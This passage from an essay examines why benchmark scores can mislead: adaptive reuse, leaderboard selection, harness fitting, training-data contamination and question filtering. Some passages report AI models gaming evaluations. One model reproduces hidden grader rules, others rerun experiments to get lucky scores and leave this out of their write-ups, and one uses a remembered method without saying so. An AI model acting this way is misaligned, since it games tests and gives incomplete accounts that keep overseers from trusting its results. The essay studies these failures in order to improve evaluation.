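This would defeat the contestant with the random sheets. Suppose there are also 10,000 training questions. A random sheet's scores on the two sets would rarely differ by four points, so the contestant would see only training scores. If the contestant reversed the answers on every sheet that scored below 50% in training and then took the majority answer to each question, the result would score about 56% on the training questions and 50% on the held-out ones. The algorithm would then probably detect the gap and return a score near 50%.

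The guarantee relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the algorithm's answers. If someone replaced one of the n held-out items, the probability of any particular series of answers would change by a factor of at most

e^(2B/(σn)),

where B is the budget and σ sets the amount of noise. With 10,000 items, a budget of 10 and σ = 0.01, the factor is 1.22. No single item then matters much, so a model that developers chose using these answers cannot depend heavily on the accidents of the test. A budget of 100 would raise the factor to 7.4, which is much weaker protection, unless the test were ten times as large or the noise ten times as strong.

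Developers can check a vast number of models this way as long as few of them overfit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The method is also hard to apply to language models because it compares held-out accuracy with accuracy on training data from the same population, and a model trained on text from across the web has no such training set.

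### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard can reveal even less, because it only has to show each team's best result so far. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed an algorithm that publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only when a submission beats the team's previous best by at least a fixed step, such as one percentage point. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. In the random-sheets example, the published score would probably change only once or twice in 400 submissions, so the contestant could not tell which of the other sheets had scored below half.

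With a step of one point, the published score can rise at most 100 times. The only feedback is which submissions raised it and to what level, so there are far fewer possible histories than the 2⁴⁰⁰ in the example. Counting them gives a bound on the error of the best published score. Apart from a constant factor, it is

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's bound again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, even though teams can react to every score. But it has a cube root in place of a square root, which makes it loose for small tests. Leaving out the constant, the bound is about 11.5 points for 400 submissions on 10,000 items, more than the 6.4 points that the majority vote of random sheets gained. The bound is more useful when there are many more submissions. With 10,000 of them, it rises only to 12.3 points, while the majority vote's gain rises to about 29.

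Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found that it worked well. The Ladder is weaker if one team can open several accounts. According to a calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test then has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

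### Why did the ImageNet ranking survive?

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years choosing image-recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested models on newly collected photographs to see how much this had distorted the results. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

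Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs in the new test rather than to years of adaptive reuse of the old one. If researchers had mainly fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of testing. Instead, newer models lost less. Each point they had gained on the old test went with slightly more than one point on the new test.

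The difficulty seems to have come from how people selected the photographs. For both tests, paid workers marked which candidate photographs showed a given object. Recht and colleagues tried to choose photographs that workers had selected about as often as those in the original test. When they instead used the photographs that workers selected most often, the models did slightly better than on the original test. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that the matching had gone wrong because only a few workers judged each photograph, so some photographs had been selected often by luck and were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

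MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition, provides a cleaner comparison. Its creators made a test set of 60,000 digits, but researchers used only 10,000 of them and the rest were lost. In 2019 Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou recovered the other 50,000, which came from the same source but had played no part in two decades of choosing models. Error rates were slightly different on the recovered digits, but the ranking of the models was still broadly reliable.

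Yadav and Bottou attributed this to comparing models on the same items. Suppose two models score 90% and 91% on 10,000 items. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 17% of the items, and the one-point gap would have a standard error of about 0.41 points. If that happened on only 3% of the items, the standard error would be about 0.17 points. An unusually easy batch of items would raise both scores and leave the gap nearly unchanged. Horia Mania and colleagues found in 2019 that ImageNet models do give the same answers much more often than their accuracies alone imply. They proved that such similarity limits overfitting from reuse, since chance inflates the best score among four hundred similar models much less than among four hundred random answer sheets.

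Hardt goes further in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, arguing that rankings are the main scientific result of benchmarks and that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar data sets. He describes ImageNot, a data set that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because they trained new models, this is evidence about the designs and doesn't show that a model already trained on ImageNet would do well on other images.

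### Choosing which models to submit

Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less stable, partly because benchmarks often combine many different tasks. If a benchmark ranks models by their average position, adding weak models can change which model comes first. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three but not the third, so A leads overall. Now add two models that rank below both on the first two tasks and between B and A on the third. A falls from second to fourth on that task, and B takes the lead overall, although neither A nor B has changed.

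Developers also choose which of their models appear on a leaderboard. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed language models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they wanted. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

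The size of the advantage depends on how precise the ratings are. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. That is a small difference in quality, but it could move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Some of the versions were presumably better than others, so part of the winner's lead would be real. A company could remove the part due to luck by collecting a fresh set of votes on the chosen version and publishing the rating from those.

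### Fitting the software around the model

A language model that carries out long tasks runs inside a harness, software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what information it can retain. Developers can fit the harness to the test without changing the model.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined methods in which an AI system repeatedly revises a harness. Earlier studies had used the same tasks to guide the revisions and to report scores. Wang and colleagues ran one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 computing tasks. Even with feedback from the test tasks, average success on one attempt across three models rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, a gain of about two tasks. Success was 82.0% with the original harness when each task was attempted five times and any pass counted.

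The 82.0% is higher than the success rate a user should expect, because the benchmark's own checks picked out the right attempts. When the models chose among their five attempts without those checks, they averaged 72.3%. Revising the harness without the checks gave 67.4%, slightly below the original harness's 68.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that revised harnesses carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent. Revision worked better in long games that give detailed feedback, where revising the harness for each game scored 80% higher than spending the same budget on repeated attempts with a fixed harness.

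These games came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, sets the score for each level at

min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is the number a good human player needs. An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so a total of 70% does not mean that the system completed 70% of the games.

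The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Before releasing it, the organisers hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The paper concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game is among the three it names as targets, so the example seems to show that the gains carried over unevenly.

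High scores on the public games are therefore hard to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran one model on each game, used a second model to rerun any game with a score below 80, and kept the higher score, which could only raise the total. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports scores close to the maximum, but presents them as results for the public games only. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), which studies an earlier benchmark in the series, acknowledges that its main setup was chosen on the same 400 tasks used for its comparisons.

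Choosing a setup on public tasks does not always inflate the score much. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the semi-private run could not use some of the system's tools and had server failures.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Did the 100% come from fitting the harness to the games?

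The adaptation contained no advice about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the two changes, which OpenAI first tested on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material before it ran out of space. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

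OpenAI looked for a fault in the harness because the original score seemed too low. Developers have less reason to look for faults that make a score too high, so corrections like this will tend to raise scores. But OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so it had little freedom to fit them to the benchmark in the way a theory can be built to fit a known result.

The gains also carried over to games outside the public set. The ARC Prize report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted harness. Reporting the best of six runs therefore made little difference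 to the adapted score.

The 99.9% came from the newer model and the adapted harness together, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness, the software around the model. The harness clearly mattered, but with much the same settings GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, which the benchmark's designers made easier. We also cannot tell from the semi-private games whether developers had trained the newer model on similar games, a problem *ARC-AGI-3* calls domain-specific overfitting.

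The adapted score shows whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn these games when it runs as OpenAI intends, while the standard score shows how well a model does when it must manage its own notes through the same simple interface as its competitors. ARC Prize defended the standard approach in July as the fairest way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

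Unlike the ImageNet ranking, the order of the leading models depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* table has GPT-6.2 ahead, 100% to 97.72%. The table does not name the harness but evidently uses adapted scores for these two models. Neither lead is large for a test of 55 games. If the games were a random sample, Hoeffding's margin would be about 18 points even for one system fixed in advance, though comparing models on the same games should be more precise.

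On the standard harness, the score rose by about 55 points from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6 in September. The same table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but that 92-point difference also reflects a change of harness, because the GPT-5.6 score comes from the standard harness and the GPT-6 score from the adapted one.

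## What does a score show if the test may have leaked into training?

Hill climbing fits a model to a test through its scores. Contamination fits it more directly, through the training data, so a correct answer to a leaked question is not use-novel, even if the examiner thinks the test was held out.

A high score on a contaminated test is weak evidence of an ability because models without the ability can reach it too. Suppose a model that knows chemistry is sixteen times as likely to pass a clean chemistry test as one that does not. If both models have memorised the answers, both will pass, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A failure is still informative, because a model that fails a test whose answers were in its training data would probably have failed a clean version too.

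### Leaked questions and similar questions

A developer can also prepare a model for a test by training it on similar questions, without using any from the test itself. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmaxxing" and call leakage of the test itself "benchleaking".

A developer might write 50,000 questions in the style of the chemistry test and train a model on them. The test questions are still unused, so Hoeffding's margin of error still applies, and the model should do about as well on new questions from the same pool. The score may overstate how well the model would do on chemistry questions in another style. If the test questions themselves leaked, the score may not even be a good guide to new questions from the same pool.

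The boundary between the two is not sharp, since one of the 50,000 questions might differ from a test question only in its numbers. Scores alone often can't distinguish them, because both can make scores drop when familiar tasks are changed slightly. Better evidence comes from test content that a model could not have worked out for itself.

### Models that write out the test

Qin and colleagues looked for such content in four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and then a question from one of 20 benchmarks. They also switched off the software's usual stop after an answer, and the models went on to write further questions and answers in the same format. They then compared these with the rest of the test set, leaving out anything that had appeared in the input.

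A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the benchmark's own answer. The model's text could differ in capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases did not count. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often met this standard. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it solved the problem it was given and then wrote out the next four in order, with their solutions. It also copied a misspelling of "example" as "examble". On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it added 15 more questions after one answer, and 14 of them completely matched questions in the test. A model that had never seen these tests would be very unlikely to do this by chance.

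In total, ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA, 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and 35% of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K, and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA. Many researchers build on public base models, so a leak can carry over to models whose own developers never used the test.

A model can produce an exact match without having seen the question in training. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of that test, including the two that matched little else. A test may also have leaked even if no model reproduces its questions. None of the models reproduced any of the competition problems in MATH-500, but a model may have learned from a question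 without reciting it in this format.

### Scores without credit for leaked questions

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
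| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last, which shows how much of its lead depended on questions it could recite. But 68.6 is not an estimate of its ability, because it might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Even a perfect programmer who had memorised the same share of HumanEval would score only 3.7% under this rule, the same as ERNIE.

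In the published figures, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when leaked questions were counted as wrong. Since 80.1% of the questions had leaked, it must have answered about 92.4% of those correctly and about 86.5% of the rest. If the rest were clean and equally hard, the leak would have added only about 5 points. But ERNIE may also have memorised many of them without reciting them, so the leak could account for anywhere from a few points to most of the score.

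The adjusted score can also be too high. HumanEval+ has largely the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough checks and rewritten solutions. Only 6% of HumanEval+ counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because the solutions no longer matched, so the model kept most of its credit for problems that it could probably recite in their original version.

### Grading rules that nobody gave the model

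Some tests have parts that a model should never see. Terminal-Bench, for example, sets practical computing tasks and uses hidden checks to decide whether a solution passes. According to Qin and colleagues, a November 2026 report from R40 Research found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 23% of its attempts, stated rules from these checks as if they were in its instructions. The report found no such cases for the previous model, Kimi K3.

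Qin and colleagues ran a similar test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers instead asked each model to list its instructions, the judge found possible hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. One task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, but the instructions didn't give the range of each voice. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks used.

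A model could guess some of these rules. Choirs have conventional vocal ranges, for example, and a more capable model might guess them better than its predecessor. But when R40 Research edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule. That is hard to explain as a sensible guess, since the new instructions ruled it out.

### Why an overlap does not reveal its effect

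Developers have found overlaps between tests and training data for years. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, note that in 2020 the developers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. Such a figure does not measure how much the scores changed.

A simple model of leakage shows what is missing. Suppose a model would solve a share a of the questions without a leak, a share L of the questions has leaked, and the model recalls the answer to a share r of those. If these are independent of one another, its expected score is

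a + L × r × (1 − a).

Suppose 80% of a test's questions leaked into training. If the model recalls every leaked answer, a score that would have been 30% without the leak rises to 86%, and one that would have been 90% rises to 98%. If the model recalls only a tenth of the leaked answers, the 30% score rises to about 36%. An examiner who finds the overlap learns what share of the questions leaked, but the size of the increase also depends on the model's score without the leak and the share of leaked answers it recalls.

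She might try to estimate the effect by comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions, as I did for ERNIE. But leaked questions may be older, easier or more widely discussed than the others, and a model might do better on them for those reasons. A cleaner test would be to train two versions of the same model and leak each question to only one of them.

### Leaking answers on purpose

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran this kind of experiment with 2,048 families of newly written tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in the programming language Python. Each family gives the model an arbitrary code name and four possible values. Only one value makes the program work, and nothing in the task reveals which one. Before testing any model, Singh ran each program with all four values to confirm that only the right one passed every check.

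Singh randomly divided the families in each language into two groups of 512 and trained two small sets of additional weights on top of the same model. One was trained on the answers to the first group and the other on the answers to the second, each with the same amount of unrelated material. For each family, Singh could compare a version of the model trained on the answer with one that was not. A difference between them could not come from some tasks being easier, because each task appeared on both sides of the comparison.

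Versions that had not seen an answer chose correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among four values. Seeing the answers raised accuracy in every case:

| Model | Language | Gain on the original tasks | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
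| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

In the restructured tasks, Singh changed the layout of the database or the names of the program's functions but kept the code name paired with the same value. So rewording a leaked test may not remove the advantage if the answer depends on a fact the model can still retrieve from memory.

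These gains are small considering that each answer appeared 64 times in training. The largest is what we would expect from a model that recalled about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest, since a guess is right a quarter of the time. The same rate of recall would add at most 0.7 points to the score of a model that could already solve 95% of the test. The gains also depend on choices in the experiment. Singh applied the additional weights at only about 28% to 44% of full strength, and the choice of language affected the two models differently. So the experiment shows that leaks can raise scores, but we can't subtract its 3 to 11 points from another model's score.

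### From one copy to three thousand

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how many copies of a test it takes to change a score. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, far fewer than the two in Singh's experiment.

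Models trained on up to ten copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. Leading models train on far more text, so the same number of copies would be a much smaller share. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from a given number of copies. We therefore can't assume that the threshold of 100 applies to a leading model.

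Training on the test also left traces before it changed the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the benchmark's written solutions. After training on a single copy of the test, almost all the models fitted the solutions better than the researchers estimated a clean model ever could, however long it trained. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the five small models it was based on. Even so, a method of detecting leaks could correctly flag a model whose score the leak had hardly affected.

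The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which seems to conflict with Singh's results. One difference is that Singh's models had to remember which value went with a code name, and rewording the task did not change that link. Schaeffer's small models seem to have memorised whole solutions, which they could recall only when given the original wording. When recall failed, they could not solve the problems by reasoning instead.

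Recall also fails more easily for long answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model that is reciting a solution picks the right next token 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will recite 100 tokens correctly 37% of the time, but 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues observed a similar effect when they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. For their largest model trained on 316 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Multiple-choice tests lack this protection because the model needs to recall only one short answer.

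Further training can also weaken the effect of a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on fresh web text, clean models began to fit the MATH solutions better than before, while heavily contaminated models began to fit them worse. Two models that trained on the same number of copies of a test can therefore end up with quite different scores.

Other researchers have tried to correct contaminated scores by interfering with how a model recalls answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, argue that these methods look better than they are because researchers judge them by average scores. Suppose a clean model would solve every question half the time. After correction, a contaminated model might solve half the questions 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time. Both models average 50%, but their results don't match on any question. Hou and colleagues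 therefore compare the models question by question. This requires a clean version of the same model, which researchers usually have only when they contaminated the model themselves.

### A training method that newer models already knew

Leakage can also affect tests that have no answer key. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published the first results of a test in which AI models have to invent a training method. The models had to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper with a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The paper came out too late to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

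After Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by luck, which is a form of specification search. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them.

Before Epoch AI finished its report, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. It based its method on a partial version of the paper's method without acknowledging this. It had also searched the supplied code for the abbreviation of the paper's method. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation.

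The same instructions tested different abilities in the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent an idea, while GPT-6 Astra had to carry out one it probably remembered. Someone who knew only the two scores might conclude that AI had become better at inventing methods. The failures are easier to interpret, because even models that remembered the paper or were given its text did not match the original result, which suggests that they still had trouble carrying out the idea.

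Novelty therefore depends on both the test and the model. Once a result is published, any later model may have trained on it, so a test like this has to be replaced as models are updated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes another approach, in which AI agents work on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the results. In two such trials, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. Each question can be used this way only while its paper stays private.

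### Keeping the questions secret

Private tests use the same protection on a larger scale, but it depends on who can see the questions. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI owned 300 problems it had commissioned for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems where it would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement.

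OpenAI also agreed verbally with Epoch AI not to train on the material, according to a statement in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps such a promise. Even if it does, it could still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, as it could by testing repeatedly on a clean benchmark. Withholding the solutions helps, but a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

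The arrangement does not mean that high scores come from leakage. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. The unrounded figure was 97.6%, which fits 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems in that tier. If so, the model missed at most one of the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Leaked solutions could explain most of the score only if OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 41 problems.

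Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public. It needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else, under terms it disclosed in 2025. Outside mathematicians could therefore check few of the problems, and could not tell which wrong answers were due to the model rather than to errors in the problems.

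Outsiders also have to rely on published scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the company had briefly changed the FrontierMath scores of two other models, which made GPT-6 Astra look much better. Astra's own score stayed the same. Readers could see the change, but without the questions they could not run the test themselves to check which scores were right.

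Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of private tests, and add that replacing the questions regularly takes a lot of work and makes scores from different years hard to compare. They propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model turns the words of a question into long lists of numbers, and it needs only some of these to begin its answer. The benchmark's makers would publish those numbers and the correct answers but keep the wording secret. Since each model uses different numbers, someone would have to translate them for every new model without changing the difficulty of the questions. The scheme also depends on nobody being able to work out the original wording from the numbers.

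Answers to unsolved problems can't leak into training, because nobody has them yet. OpenAI said in its announcement that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The solutions were temporally novel as well as use-novel, although the model may have learned useful ideas from published work. They are better evidence of mathematical ability than a high score on a leaked test, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many open problems the model tried and failed to solve.

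## Do tests chosen after seeing a model's behaviour count for less?

If someone writes a test after a model has finished training, the test cannot have been in the training data. But by then the writer can also see how the model behaves, and may pick questions that produce the result she wants.

The critic described earlier publishes only the two hundred chemistry questions that a model got wrong, so the model scores zero on them. None of the questions leaked, but she could have built such a test against any model that makes mistakes, so we learn almost nothing from the score.

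### New questions of the same kind

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested how far language models had memorised GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that ERNIE later recited. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, which they called GSM1k. To check that the two sets were about equally hard, they compared how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

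Some models were up to 8 points less accurate on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation was part of the cause. Even the models that dropped most solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned some mathematics.

A benchmark can also add new questions continually. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects problems from programming contests along with their publication dates, so examiners can score each model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. If a model does much worse on these newer problems than on older ones, the older ones may have leaked into its training data, or the contests may have become harder.

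A drop in score is harder to interpret when the new version is deliberately more difficult. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) updates a benchmark that tests whether an AI system's code is good enough for a real project to accept. The new version's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than before, and the grading is stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped from third of the six listed models to last.

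SWE-2's score might have fallen further because the model was better prepared for the old tasks, or because it is worse at large ones. The new scores are a better guide to how the models handle big changes to code, but we cannot work out from them how much of the old scores came from familiarity.

### Changing familiar tasks

Another approach is to alter tasks that a model may already know. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and the automatic checks to match.

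According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were original when published, and nobody had submitted their solutions to the relevant public projects. That limits leakage into models trained before publication, but developers could still train later models on these tasks or similar ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication of MaxxBench that tested two models on original and altered tasks, using the same harness for both. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Qin and colleagues think the drops suggest that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks.

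But the altered tasks may be harder. Even an easy new requirement is one more thing to get wrong. If Kimi meets a new requirement 81% of the time, independently of its other mistakes, its success rate falls from 83.8% to 68%. For DeepSeek, a rate of 82% would account for the drop. So both drops are about what we would expect if the alterations added a small step that each model gets right roughly four times in five. Familiarity with the old tasks might explain why a model fails such an easy step, but so might carelessness.

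Running both versions on a comparable model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared could help separate these explanations. If that model dropped by 10 points, the new tasks would seem to be about 10 points harder, and familiarity might account for the other 6 points of Kimi's drop. Skilled programmers could provide a similar comparison. Examining the failed solutions could also help. An agent that keeps using the old filename after the instructions have changed is probably following a habit, as Kimi seemed to do when it obeyed a hidden rule that its new instructions contradicted.

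We also can't conclude that Kimi overfitted more than DeepSeek, because their drops differ by only 2.5 points, or about two of the 89 tasks.

How a designer chooses which familiar tasks to alter can also distort the result. A task that no model solves cannot show a drop. *RealSWE* (2026), which measures how coding agents cope with realistic requests, left out DeepSWE partly for this reason. Only 19 DeepSWE tasks were suitable, and the strongest of four models solved none of them even before any change. Designers therefore have a reason to start from tasks a model has solved. But if they keep only the tasks that a model solved on one attempt, the model's score on those tasks is 100% by construction and will usually fall on a second attempt, even if the tasks stay the same. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by running the original tasks again, four times each.

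### Keeping only the questions a model failed

Test designers more often select in the other direction, because they want difficult questions. They write many draft questions, try them on a current model, and keep the ones it gets wrong. This makes that model look weaker than it is.

Suppose a designer writes 1,000 draft problems. A model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in the easier half and a 10% chance of solving each one in the harder half. The model attempts each problem once, and the designer keeps the ones it fails.

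| | Easier drafts | Harder drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failed on the first attempt and kept | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Kept drafts solved on a second attempt | 120 | 45 | 165 (25% of those kept) |
| All drafts solved on a second attempt | 300 | 50 | 350 (35% of all drafts) |

The model scores 0% on the published test if the designer uses its first answers, about 25% if someone tests it again, and 35% on the drafts before filtering. Its ability is the same in all three cases. The score rises to about 25% on the retest because some of the first failures were bad luck. The score on the unfiltered drafts is higher still because the filter removed more easy drafts than hard ones. If a company released the same model under a new name, it could report a gain of about 25 points.

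The filter can also distort comparisons. Suppose a rival model also solves 35% of the drafts, but its successes are unrelated to the first model's. It would score about 35% on the published test, ten points more than the first model on its second attempt. The two models are equally good, and the gap appears only because the designer chose questions that the first model had failed.

### Humanity's Last Exam

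The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, in early 2025. Question writers had to try each question on several leading models before experts reviewed it, and the organisers generally rejected questions that the models could answer. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went on to human review.

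When the organisers retested the models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%. The organisers attributed these non-zero scores partly to randomness in the models' answers, and warned against treating small gains near zero as progress. The low scores at launch therefore don't measure how often the models could answer questions that experts would ordinarily write. By late 2025 the best later models, which nobody had used to filter the questions, scored above 35%, a far larger gain than a second attempt could explain.

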